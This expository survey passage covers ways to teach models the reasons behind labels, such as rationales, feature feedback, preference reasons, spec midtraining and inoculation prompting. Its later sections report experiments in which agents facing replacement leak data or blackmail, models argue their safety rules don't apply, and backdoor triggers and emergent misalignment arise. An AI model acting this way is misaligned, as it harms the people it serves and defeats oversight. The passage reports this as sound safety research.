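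If the training data include some counterexamples, annotators may not need to mark regions. When 5% of the Waterbirds training images broke the correlation, AFR reached 90.4% accuracy on the worst group without any maps, and Yang's method reached 87.1%.

Random errors in the maps did little harm. Blurring or inverting 15% of the maps left worst-group accuracy on the fully correlated data between 84% and 85%. A consistent error by the vision-language model, such as always including the water around a duck, would be more serious. Yang acknowledges that the classifier could inherit such errors.

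### Why a matching map is not enough

The Waterbirds table also shows that a classifier's map can improve while its behaviour doesn't. Giving both classes equal weight moved the map's peak onto the bird in 13% more of the images, but worst-group accuracy fell by 7 points. AFR's map peaked on the bird slightly more often than GALS's, but its worst-group accuracy was 19 points lower.

Each cell in a class activation map summarizes a large part of the image, so a cell over the bird can also carry information about the water around it. A classifier whose map highlights the bird can therefore still be using the background.

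Input gradients have a different weakness because they measure only the effect of very small changes. Suppose a network adds 4/(1 + e^(−20(p − 0.5))) to its score, where p is 1 for a polite customer and 0 for a rude one. The slope is about 0.004 at both values, so the penalty is almost zero, but going from rude to polite raises the score by about 4, enough to change the decision from a refusal to a refund. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are only first-order approximations. The problem is worst for yes-or-no features, because values between 0 and 1 never occur in the data.

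An overseer should therefore use a disagreement test to judge whether a rationale worked. A map can show where to look for a problem, but one that looks right is not evidence that the model ignores the background.

### Naming what separates two cases

Annotators may find it easier to compare two cases than to explain one. In *discriminative feature feedback*, the learner justifies each prediction by citing an earlier case with the same label. If the prediction is wrong, the teacher gives the right label and names a feature that distinguishes the new case from the cited one. In *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018) give the example of a learner that calls a seahorse a mammal because it resembles a horse. The teacher replies that it is a fish and lives in water. The feature only has to separate seahorses and similar fish from horses and similar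 mammals, so it doesn't matter that some other mammals live in water too.

In the shop, the learner first sees a refused request (0000) and makes refusal its default. When a granted request arrives (1111), it predicts a refusal and cites the first case. The clerk corrects it and points out that the item is faulty, so the learner adds the rule "refund if faulty". If that is the whole policy, the learner makes no more mistakes. If the policy also required politeness, the learner would make one more mistake, on a rude customer with a broken kettle. The clerk would point out the rudeness, and the learner would add "and not rude" to its rule.

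Dasgupta and colleagues prove a limit on the number of mistakes. They assume that the cases fall into m groups, that all cases in a group have the same label, and that a single feature separates any two groups with different labels. The learner then makes at most m² mistakes:

1. It keeps at most one rule for each group, so it never has more than m rules.
2. Each rule starts with one condition. Every further condition excludes at least one more group, so no rule has more than m conditions.
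3. Each mistake adds exactly one condition, and there is room for at most m × m of them.

With five groups, the learner makes at most 25 mistakes, regardless of the number of features. In a trial on 101 animals with 21 features and seven classes, the learner made 14 mistakes, although a program chose the distinguishing features at random.

*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) gives an extreme example of how naming a feature can reduce a learner's mistakes. In the example, the correct label always equals the value of one feature, but the learner doesn't know which. With feature feedback, the learner makes only one mistake, because the teacher then names the feature. With labels alone and 1,024 features, the learner must make ten mistakes on the hardest sequence of cases, because each mistake rules out only half of the remaining candidates.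 With infinitely many features, the number of mistakes has no limit.

The savings shrink if the teacher gives wrong answers. If a learner makes at most d mistakes with a perfect teacher, Bar Oz and colleagues' algorithm makes at most (k + 1)·d + k when k of the teacher's answers are wrong. For d = 10 and k = 5, the limit rises from 10 mistakes to 65. They prove that for some problems no algorithm can do much better. In ordinary learning from labels, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes plus a term that grows with √(k·d), so in the worst case a wrong reason adds more mistakes than a wrong label.

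The learner in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) limits the damage by adding a condition only after the teacher has named the same feature more often than errors could explain. It also deletes rules that grow too long. With five groups and two exceptional cases that never repeat the same wrong feature, it makes at most 84 mistakes, and this bound still doesn't depend on the number of features.

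These algorithms write the named feature into an explicit rule, which nobody can do with the weights of a neural network. But an overseer can ask annotators what separates a case the model got wrong from a similar earlier one, then use the features they name most often to choose masks, new examples or disagreement tests.

### Training a model to write the explanation

A developer can also train a language model to produce the annotator's written reason along with the answer. *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Ross, Peters and Marasović, 2022) tested this on six models of 140 to 774 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers measured accuracy on all test questions, on "hard" ones where spurious words suggest the wrong answer, and on questions that people had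 edited to change the answer.

With 1,000 training examples, one of the larger models, BART-large, gave these results in per cent:

| Training data | All questions | Hard questions | Edited questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.6 | 73.8 | 71.2 |
| Labels and explanations | 85.7 | 75.9 | 73.0 |
| Labels and shuffled explanations | 84.0 | 71.3 | 69.1 |

Attaching explanations to the wrong examples lowered all three scores, so the content of the explanations mattered, not just the additional writing task. The gains were small, however, and with up to 100,000 examples, explanations made most of the models worse on the hard questions. Within each family of models, explanations generally helped the larger version more or hurt it less.

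The kind of explanation also mattered. On commonsense questions, explaining why the right answer is right raised BART-large's accuracy on hard questions by 2.2 points. Explaining why the other answers are wrong lowered it by 3.7 points, and combining the two lowered it by 1.7. Length didn't explain the difference, since shortening the longer explanations didn't turn the losses into gains.

All these models gave the answer before the explanation, so the explanations could affect answers only by changing the weights during training. The results are weak evidence about current models that reason before they answer, but shuffling the explanations is still an easy and useful control.

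Highlights worked better than written explanations in some work from the same period. Ross, Peters and Marasović report that Stacey and colleagues trained a model's attention, its internal weighting of words, to match human highlights on the same kind of sentence task. This improved accuracy on both familiar and out-of-distribution data.

### Reasons attached to preferences

Preference data pose a similar problem when labels record which response the annotator preferred but not why. *R-Align* (2026) points out that reward models trained on such labels can overemphasize length and formatting. Even reward models that write out their reasoning usually get feedback only on the final verdict.

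Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, add a written reason r to each pair and train the model to produce it. For each pair, the loss is

L = −log σ(m) − γ · log π(r | prompt, winner, loser)

where m is the score gap in the winner's favour, as in ordinary DPO, and π is the probability the model gives to the reason. Their method matched ordinary DPO with as little as a third of the data, and for the same amount of data it won 8 to 9 percentage points more comparisons against the model before preference training. It was also less prone to long-winded answers, and responses became much shorter when the reasons mentioned conciseness.

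A language model wrote these reasons after learning which response had won, so they are plausible guesses at why the judge chose it. If a judge picked an answer for its length and the language model writes that it won for its thoroughness, training reinforces the judge's mistake and pairs it with a convincing but wrong reason.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used reasons given by human experts. In one example, the task was to write advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini both picked the response that the experts preferred. The experts had given four reasons, including that the other response omitted the product name and was too long. o3 identified three of these reasons, while o3-mini identified none and instead praised the preferred response's emojis and its heading, which included a promise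 of fewer than 100 characters.

To train a reward model, they had GPT-5 split the experts' comments into separate points, and another language model matched these with the reasons that the reward model listed. The reward is

R = (average precision of the reasons) × (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0)

Average precision is higher when the matching reasons come early in the list. Suppose the experts gave four reasons. If the reward model's first and third reasons match, it scores (1/1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If only its fourth and fifth match, it scores (1/4 + 2/5)/4 = 0.16. If its verdict is wrong, it scores 0 regardless of its reasons.

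The method raised accuracy over training on verdicts alone by 3% on one benchmark of reward models, to 87.1%, and by 7% on another, to 82.0%. The share of the experts' reasons that the model found rose from 25% to 37%, so it still missed most of them. The reward also applies only to reasons the model writes down, so a model could learn to list good reasons but choose on other grounds. An overseer can check for this by testing the model on pairs in which the better response is less polished.

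Model-written reasons can still help predict preferences. *RationalRewards* (2026) reports that, on three image generation and editing benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on reasons tied to known preferences beat every open reward model that outputs only a score. Those benchmarks measure agreement with human preferences, which can favour spurious features.

### When the reasons are wrong or incomplete

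Annotators may not know why they chose a label. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects evidence that output length distorts people's judgments, and that agreement with the user's beliefs is among the best predictors of which response people prefer. Few annotators would give either as a reason. When one of these influences a label, the stated reason may describe the intended feature better than the label does, and a conflict between the two is a reason to recheck the label.

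People also differ in what they mark. Zaidan and colleagues' four annotators highlighted between 5 and 11 phrases per review on average. Other people had marked, at least in part, 76% of the most thorough annotator's phrases and 91% of the least thorough annotator's. Two annotators who disagreed about some reviews highlighted the same words for opposite labels, including a passage that begins "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". Wang, Liu and colleagues had three people annotate each of 350 pieces of creative writing, then discarded every case with a disagreement, which left 207. Discarding disagreements makes the remaining reasons more reliable but removes many of the hard cases.

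Highlights can't easily show how features combine. If a clerk marks both "cracked lid" and "receipt attached", the policy could require either or both. In Ross and colleagues' small images, a mask could identify the corners but couldn't show that their colours had to match. Rules like these need a written explanation or more examples.

Removing one spurious feature can shift the model's reliance to another, as the title of *Reward Bias Substitution* suggests. In the refund data, a mask on politeness alone leaves seven lists, six of which still require a short message or a weekday. Treating a feature as irrelevant everywhere can also make the model ignore it where it matters. The same paper reports that two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. Masks for individual examples avoid this, since an annotator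 can mark length as irrelevant for a factual question but not for a request for a detailed essay.

A second annotator who hasn't seen the labels can check the highlighted rationales. If this person can't work out the label from the highlighted text alone, the rationale is incomplete. If they can work it out from the rest of the text, the highlights have missed some of the evidence.

### Reasons or more labels

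Zaidan and colleagues timed their annotators. Three of the four took between 1.6 and 2.4 times as long to label and highlight a review as to label it, and the fourth took 4.5 times as long. If we assume that highlighting doubles the time, their results compare as follows:

| Reviews labelled | Reviews highlighted | Cost, in labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 800 | 86.9% |
| 800 | 400 | 1,200 | 89.2% |
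| 800 | 800 | 1,600 | 89.3% |
| 1,600 | 0 | 1,600 | 88.5% |
| 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 | 91.7% |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 92.2% |

A model trained on 800 highlighted reviews did slightly better than one trained on 1,600 plain reviews, which took the same time to annotate, but the difference was fewer than two of the 200 test reviews. Highlighting half of the reviews gave nearly the whole benefit. One annotator took 4.5 times as long when highlighting, and would probably have used the time better by labeling more reviews.

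That comparison applies when more labels still help. If the features are completely correlated, further labels of the same kind add nothing, and collecting reasons is a better use of time even when the annotator is slow. The overseer can check which case applies by first training on the labels and running a disagreement test. If the model fails, a sensible next step is to collect reasons for a few hundred examples and repeat the test.

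Where inputs are easy to edit, as in most text, annotators might better spend their time editing them into minimal pairs, which work with any training method and also show how features combine. Masks and regions are more useful for images, which are hard to edit convincingly. If the same reason applies to every example, annotators don't need to mark it each time. A program can mask a fixed field such as the date, and in Yang's method a single word replaced the masks for a whole data set.

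## Teaching the reasons in documents before the demonstrations

When one reason applies to every example, an overseer can also explain it before the model sees any of them. In *model spec midtraining*, developers train a language model on documents that describe how it should behave and why, then fine-tune it on demonstrations of that behaviour. A *model spec*, which some companies call a constitution, is a developer's written description of how a model should behave.

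The shop's refund data would stay the same, so all 15 lists of required features would still fit it. The documents are meant to change the learner's inductive bias so that it picks "faulty" from those lists.

### From a specification to a trained model

The method, which Li and colleagues introduced, has four steps:

1. **Write the specification.** The shop might write: "The assistant refunds faulty items because the customer paid for something that works. Manners, message length and the day of the week have no bearing on this."
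2. **Generate documents about it.** A language model writes thousands of varied texts, such as memos, news articles and forum threads, each about some part of the specification. One might be a trade magazine's account of a rude customer who got a refund for a broken kettle, with the manager explaining why.
3. **Train on the documents.** The model learns to predict their text, just as in pretraining.
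4. **Fine-tune on demonstrations.** The model now learns from chats in which an assistant behaves as the specification describes.

Developers often mix ordinary pretraining text into the third step to preserve the model's other abilities. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used equal amounts of pretraining text and the step's own training data.

The document format seems to matter. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) converted documents about the constitution of Anthropic's Claude models into chats in which a user asks about the assistant's values. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the chats. The researchers suspect that models pick up facts mainly from documents during pretraining, while chats teach them how to use those facts.

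Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash, recommends planning each document around one trait, an action that shows it and the reason for that action, then having a strong language model criticize the draft and rewrite it from scratch. The team also warns against documents that only ever show the trait in use. In its early chat data, an assistant repeatedly asked for clarification when it was sensible to do so, and the trained model then asked for clarification even about "What is 1+1?" The shop's documents should therefore also describe polite customers who are refused a refund because their kettles work.

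### Two explanations for the same cheese preferences

Li and colleagues tested the idea on deliberately ambiguous demonstrations, in which an assistant expresses cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. The preferred cheeses are both more affordable and more American, so the demonstrations fit a general preference for affordable things, a general preference for American things, or only a taste in cheese.

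The researchers wrote two specifications that explained these preferences, one by affordability and the other by pro-American values. They trained a separate Llama 3.1-8B base model (one that has only been pretrained) on documents about each specification, then fine-tuned both models on the same cheese data. The first model then preferred affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

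Documents that praise affordability might produce the first result on their own. To test this, the researchers trained other models on the same documents and on general instruction data, but left out the cheese preferences. These models showed the intended value less than the models trained on both the documents and the cheese preferences. The cheese data therefore strengthened whichever value the documents had given as the reason, although those data favour neither value.

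### Agents that face replacement

A more practical test used Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B as a company's email agent. The agent learns from its messages that the company may replace it, and it can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data. The specification explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means when the model may be mistaken. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were short conversations with no emails to act on.

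The table shows how often the agents took a harmful action, in per cent.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor demonstrations | 68 | 54 |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5 | 7 |

Baines and colleagues retested the released models and got similar results, with 3% and 11% for the last row. Training on documents and then on demonstrations without written reasoning also beat training on demonstrations with reasoning. This is useful to developers who prefer not to train a model's reasoning directly because they may want to monitor it for signs of bad intentions.

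Li and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000, with the documents fixed at 41 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Training on the documents first helped at every number of demonstrations. With this training, Qwen2.5-32B needed about a fortieth as many demonstrations to reach the same result. Qwen3-32B needed about a sixtieth as many without written reasoning and a tenth as many with it.

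But with enough demonstrations, written reasoning alone did as well on Qwen3-32B, and harmful actions fell close to zero with or without documents. Only a harder test could show whether the documents still helped at that point. For now, the case for documents is strongest when good demonstrations are scarce.

The specification and the test both dealt with shutdown and self-preservation, so the models had to carry the specification's lessons from conversation to action, but not to a new subject. Kutasov and colleagues come closer to testing a new subject. They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, none aimed at blackmail, and then on a small set of ordinary chats. In a scenario where the model can blackmail an employee, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

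### Bare rules, reasons and subrules

An overseer writing a specification can use the space to explain reasons or to add more detailed rules. Li and colleagues compared three specifications built on the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second explained the values behind each rule, and the third split the rules into enough subrules to match the length of the second. The amount of training data was the same for all three.

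Both longer versions reduced harmful actions compared with the bare rules. They differed more in how often models reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify doing harm:

| Specification | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found hardly any benefit from giving reasons. The researchers trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to follow a specification with five rules, first on documents, then on demonstrations, and finally by rewarding answers that followed it. One version of the specification gave no reasons for the rules. Another said that the rules were binding because the specification assigned them. The third derived four of the rules from the fifth, loyalty to America, for example by arguing that America's lead in AI depends on the world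 trusting American AI. The three resulting models did about equally well on tests of honesty and misalignment.

The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, which broke one of the rules. The original gpt-oss-20b's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models that had learned the rules reached 60% by then and had nearly caught up after 120 steps. In 92% of their harmful answers, they first argued that their rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model. One reasoned that a shiv was "just a small weapon". The models that had also learned the reasons for the rules argued this way about as often as the one that had learned only the rules.

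These results are hard to compare directly because Li and colleagues' demonstrations supported the rules, whereas Khursheed and colleagues' rewards contradicted them. Khursheed and colleagues also gave weaker reasons, since loyalty to America is a roundabout reason to avoid harm, and trained only one model per specification. I think reasons can help a model choose between rules that the training signal leaves open, but can't preserve a rule when the overseer's rewards penalize following it.

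### Why OpenAI found so little

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a mostly negative result in March 2026. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025. They trained one on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs choose the right action, and another on the same number of documents in which AIs choose the wrong one. The third got no documents. They then gave all three the same reasoning training on maths, coding and question answering, but no safety training.

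- **Questions close to the documents.** On multiple-choice questions about similar scenarios, the models ranked as expected, with the good-AI documents first and the bad-AI documents last.
- **Chat tests.** On five of seven tests, the good and bad documents led to similar scores. Each did better on one of the other two. Both models scored at least as well as the one without documents on all seven.
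- **Agent tests.** Average scores didn't differ significantly between the three models.

Since even the documents in which AIs behaved badly sometimes helped, OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made alignment a more prominent topic for the model.

Google DeepMind's results with Gemini 3 Flash were more encouraging. The team trained the model on documents about its desired traits and on chats that demonstrated them. The team then tested the model as a therapist with a deluded client, as an agent under pressure to break constraints, as an agent facing replacement, and in conversations where another model tried to make it violate its traits. The chats improved behaviour on all four tests. The documents helped on most of them, often adding to the improvement from the chats. The traits carried over to new situations, but much of the improvement came from the chats.

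The four studies differed in several ways at once:

| Model | Subject of the documents | Demonstrations of the behaviour | Reported later reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | The specification and its reasons | Yes | None |
| o4-mini-sized model | AIs in general, choosing well or badly | None | Maths, coding and question answering |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini's own traits | Yes | None |
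| Claude | Claude's constitution and stories about good AIs | In some versions | Avoiding harm |

One possible explanation is that no demonstrations followed OpenAI's documents, so the documents had no examples to explain. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Claude models improved after training on documents and ordinary chats alone. Missing reasons aren't the cause either, since OpenAI's documents gave reasons for the AIs' choices. However, the documents were about AIs in general rather than rules for the model itself.

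Later training may matter more than the documents. Kutasov and colleagues found that the documents' benefit lasted through reinforcement learning, but that training also rewarded harmless behaviour. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) reports that the advantage from its documents disappeared after 5,000 examples of unrelated instruction training. In an experiment by Baines and colleagues, documents raised the share of choices that followed the documents' rule by 34 percentage points when the later training used demonstrations, but by only 8 when it used rewards and no written reasoning.

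The choice of tests also contributes to the disagreement. All four studies included some version of the scenario in which an agent faces replacement, and OpenAI's blackmail test was one of the few where documents clearly helped. Both models trained on documents did substantially better on it than the model trained without them, and the model trained on good-AI documents did better than the one trained on bad-AI documents.

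Nobody has yet varied these factors one at a time. An overseer should run the disagreement test right after the demonstrations and again after all later training, to tell whether a missing effect was never there or has worn off. Midtraining also takes considerable effort. Google DeepMind's team spent many weeks on it without a positive result and often damaged the model's other abilities. Starting from a pretrained model that had not yet learned to chat seemed to help.

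### Demonstrations that contradict the documents

Baines and colleagues invented a shipping task to test how easily demonstrations can override the documents. The model assigns crews to voyages, either by following a charter that never mentions price or by picking the cheapest crew. The researchers trained two versions of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about one approach or the other. They then gave both versions the same 8,192 demonstrations, in which the crew required by the charter was always the cheapest.

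When the two approaches later disagreed, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the demonstrations (2%) with ones that contradicted the documents. When they repeated the fine-tuning, the rates fell to 13% and 46%.

Demonstrations that contradict the charter could outweigh the documents even for a learner that weighs evidence sensibly. Suppose the documents make "follow the charter" a million times more likely than "choose the lowest price" as the intended rule, and each contradictory demonstration is twice as likely under the price rule. Then 20 such demonstrations are enough to cancel the documents, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. The other demonstrations don't help the charter, because they are equally likely under both rules. An overseer therefore has to look for contradictory demonstrations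 before training, including the few that come from careless labelling.

Asking the model about its rules won't reveal this failure. The model trained on contradictory demonstrations still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. Google DeepMind's team likewise found that its early models could list their traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation.

Documents also only partly make up for missing demonstrations. In another experiment, the demonstrations followed the charter but covered only five of its seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air applied the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% without charter documents. For the smaller Gemma 3 27B, the rates were 37% with the documents and 26% without. These gains shrank when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone apply them. Any rule that matters should therefore appear in at least some demonstrations,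 and the documents should include worked examples.

### Does the model use the reason?

The cheese result has two possible explanations. The model may use the stated reason to interpret the demonstrations, and so learn to prefer cream cheese for its affordability. Or the documents may just make the model more likely to draw on affordability as a value, whatever the demonstrations are about.

To look for the first effect, Baines and colleagues repeated the cheese experiment as closely as they could on six models. They trained each with and without the documents, and with and without the cheese data. If T is how strongly a model shows the value, their measure is

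I = T(both) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

Suppose a model picks the affordable item 30% of the time with neither the documents nor the cheese data, 35% with only the cheese data, and 50% with only the documents (invented numbers). If the two effects add, using both gives 55% and I is zero. If using both gives 75%, I is 0.20, because the combination raises the rate by 20 percentage points more than the sum of the separate effects.

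| Model | I for affordability | I for pro-American values |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.04 | 0.16* |
| Gemma | 0.12* | 0.04* |
| OLMo | −0.01 | 0.09* |
| Qwen | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| Mistral Nemo | 0.20* | 0.01 |
| Granite | 0.08* | 0.06* |

An asterisk marks figures whose 95% interval lies above zero, though the interval for Gemma's second figure only just does. The combined effect exists in some models but is unreliable. In Llama, the model family used in the original experiment, it appeared for only one of the two values. Each result comes from a single training run.

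Even a positive I doesn't prove that the model used the reason. OLMo was less pro-American with documents and cheese data than with documents alone. Its I is positive only because the cheese data lowered its score even more when it hadn't seen the documents. Measuring in percentages can also make I positive when neither the documents nor the cheese data changes the other's effect on the odds. If each triples the odds of a pro-American answer, a model that starts at 10% goes to 25% with either one and to 50% with both, which gives an I of 0.10.

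*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that models use explanations. The researchers used documents describing AIs that behave unsafely in a special mode, for research purposes, and normally outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on harmful advice, with prompts that placed it in this mode (a relative of inoculation prompting, which the next section covers). Outside the mode, the model gave harmful advice 31.5 percentage points less often than a model trained without the documents or the prompts, and it did 20 points better on broader misalignment tests. If the documents had only made unsafe behaviour easier to elicit, the model should have behaved worse.

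However, some of the benefit didn't depend on that explanation. Documents in which the mode made AIs talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or changed nothing, still reduced misalignment by 9 and 13 points on average. In a larger model, these documents worked about as well as the ones about unsafe behaviour.

A modified cheese experiment could separate the two explanations. It needs a second set of demonstrations, say about drinks, in which the preferred ones are again both affordable and American. Every document mentions both facts about the products it discusses but gives only one of them as the reason:

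| Documents | Reason for the cheeses | Reason for the drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | Affordable | American |
| Set 2 | American | Affordable |

Both sets describe the same preferences and mention and praise each value equally often. The overseer trains one model on each set, then fine-tunes one copy of each on the cheese data and another on the drinks data. The test offers new choices between a cheap foreign product and an expensive American one. If A is the log-odds of choosing the cheap one, the result is

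R = [A(set 1, cheese) − A(set 2, cheese)] − [A(set 1, drinks) − A(set 2, drinks)]

If the documents only make the values available, it shouldn't matter which reason goes with which product, and R should be close to zero. If the model uses the reasons, R should be clearly positive. Cheese data should then make the model favour cheap products after set 1 and American ones after set 2, and drinks data should do the opposite. Using log-odds also avoids the problem with percentages. With four repetitions, the experiment takes eight midtraining runs and 16 short fine-tuning runs, which is feasible on a model of 8 billion parameters.

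## Instructions and labels attached to the training examples

An overseer can use documents to explain a reason once for all the examples that follow. The overseer can also attach a line to each training example, such as "decide by the condition of the item" or a note on who judged the answer. The line can name a feature, unlike a cue that only marks an example as a lesson, and it can differ between examples.

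As with such a cue, the model must first learn to respond to the line. It can't learn this from the shop's data, because a model that ignores the line still gets every answer right.

### Teaching a model to focus on a named feature

Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, train models to obey such lines. In their method, Focus Instruction Tuning, a training example can carry an instruction to focus on one feature, to ignore one, or to do both at once. A few examples carry no instruction. Each value of a spurious feature has an answer assigned to it, and the model has to give that answer when told to focus on the feature. Otherwise it has to give the true answer. For a polite customer whose kettle works, the targets would be:

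| Instruction | Target |
|---|---|
| None | no refund |
| Focus on the fault | no refund |
| Ignore politeness | no refund |
| Focus on politeness | refund |

The rest is ordinary supervised training. Since the target depends on the instruction, a model that doesn't read it makes errors.

In one experiment, models judged whether one sentence follows from another, and the spurious feature was the text's genre. The models were trained on three genres and tested on three new ones. With instructions that directed them to the meaning, they still reached over 80% accuracy, and rewording the instructions made little difference. In a second experiment, Lamb and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in which a social stereotype suggests a wrong answer. They trained models on six kinds of stereotype and tested them on three others, and accuracy was about as high on the new kinds as on the old ones.

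The three new features were all stereotypes about social groups, which probably appeared often in the models' pretraining data, so the result is weaker evidence that a model could ignore something like an unfamiliar formatting habit. The method also requires the overseer to name each feature, annotate it in every example and know which answer it would suggest. In the genre experiment, each genre also occurred equally often with each true answer, so the data already separated the two features.

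An overseer who has such data for a task could train on them directly. The method would be more useful if a model could learn to obey "focus on" from well-annotated tasks and then apply it to ambiguous ones, like the shop's refunds. This is still a conjecture, because Lamb and colleagues tested the instructions on finished models and did not attach them to examples in a later training set.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

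In *inoculation prompting*, the overseer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted feature or trait. The training answers stay the same, and the overseer removes the instruction after training. Two teams published the idea in October 2025.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model almost never used Spanish on new prompts without that line, but it still often wrote in capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, the model rarely wrote in capitals but still often used Spanish. They also trained a model on answers that were half in Spanish and half in French, and it used Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish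 half, the model reliably answered in French.

The proposed explanation is that training changes a model only where its predictions differ from the training answers. A model told to speak Spanish already predicts Spanish, so the Spanish in the answers does little to change its general habits. It does not predict capital letters, so it learns to use them.

In one test, Tan and colleagues first taught a small model to associate "You are Bob" with Spanish answers. The phrase then worked about as well for inoculation as a direct request for Spanish. A similar association between "Alice" and capital letters worked less well. *Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that inoculation prompts lower a model's loss on data that show the trait. Random sentences and neutral instructions hardly protected the models, which kept at least 95% of the trait.

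Another explanation is that the instruction turns misbehaviour into obedience, so the model doesn't learn to defy its users. This was the original theory, according to a member of the other October paper's team who commented on *Inoculation prompting*, a post about that paper. The commenter now thinks the method works by making the model behave worse than the training data, so training doesn't strengthen the bad behaviour.

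That paper is by Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), also titled *Inoculation Prompting*. They tested the method in four settings:

| Training data | What the instruction told the model | Result once they removed it |
|---|---|---|
| Code that passes only the visible test | To write code that fails on other inputs | Two of four prompts gave more correct solutions than before training |
| Restaurant reviews with high scores only if they mention ambiance | That reviews about ambiance score higher | The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost when the correlation was reversed |
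| Maths replies to users who are always right | To behave as if the user's solution is correct | Less agreement with wrong solutions, usually with slightly lower maths accuracy |
| Persuasive but abusive Reddit replies | To write a mean or harassing reply | Four of five prompts reduced harassment |

The wording of the instructions mattered a great deal. In the maths setting, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if …" made the instruction much less effective. Asking for praise in the training prompts reduced the model's later praise but not its agreement with wrong answers. In the review setting, naming the wrong concept, such as food, worked much worse than naming ambiance.

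The review experiment is the closest to the refund problem, but mentioning ambiance showed only whether a score was high or low, so the model still had to learn which of five scores to give. If the shop added "refund polite customers" to its prompts, an obedient model would already get every past case right, so training wouldn't teach it to reward politeness or to check for faults. The instruction protects a model that already knows what refunds are for, but it can't teach the policy to one that doesn't.

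The method can also stop narrow training from having broad effects. For example, fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Tan and colleagues almost eliminated this effect by adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples in three data sets, one of which contained only odd tastes in art and music.

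The researchers also defended against a hidden trigger in 12,000 code examples, half of which were insecure and marked by a special string. They used an instruction stating that the model was evil only when the prompt contained an unusual token. This instruction worked without naming the string, and the researchers did not have to know which examples contained it.

These experiments all used supervised fine-tuning. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in the company's production reinforcement learning. Mallen, a co-author of the Wichers paper, points out that general instructions were enough in that setting, while supervised fine-tuning needed specific ones. This is likely because in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers with the instruction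 in its context, so the instruction already elicits whatever those answers contain. In supervised fine-tuning, the instruction has to match answers that someone else wrote.

### How strongly the instruction must elicit the trait

Wichers and colleagues describe the method with a simple model. Let T be how strongly a model shows a trait, and T* the level in the training answers. They assume that training brings the trait to T* whenever the instruction is present, and that a fraction k of this change carries over to prompts without it:

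T(after, no instruction) = T(before, no instruction) + k · [T* − T(before, with instruction)]

If k is 1, the change carries over completely. If k is 0, the model shows it only when the instruction is present.

Suppose a model flatters users in 10% of its replies, and 90% of the training replies contain flattery (invented numbers). The last two columns show how often the trained model flatters once the instruction is gone:

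| Flattery the instruction elicits before training | Left to learn | If k = 1 | If k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 points | 90% | 50% |
| 70% | 20 points | 30% | 20% |
| 90% | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | −10 points | 0% | 5% |

An instruction that elicits more of the trait than the data contain makes training push the trait down.

The same equation applies to the traits the overseer wants. Suppose the data would also raise the rate of clear explanations from 20% to 80%. If the instruction to flatter doesn't affect clarity, the trained model reaches 80% when k is 1 but only 50% when k is 0.5. If the instruction also raises clarity to 60% before training, the trained model reaches only 40%, even when k is 1. A good instruction therefore strongly elicits the unwanted trait without affecting other traits.

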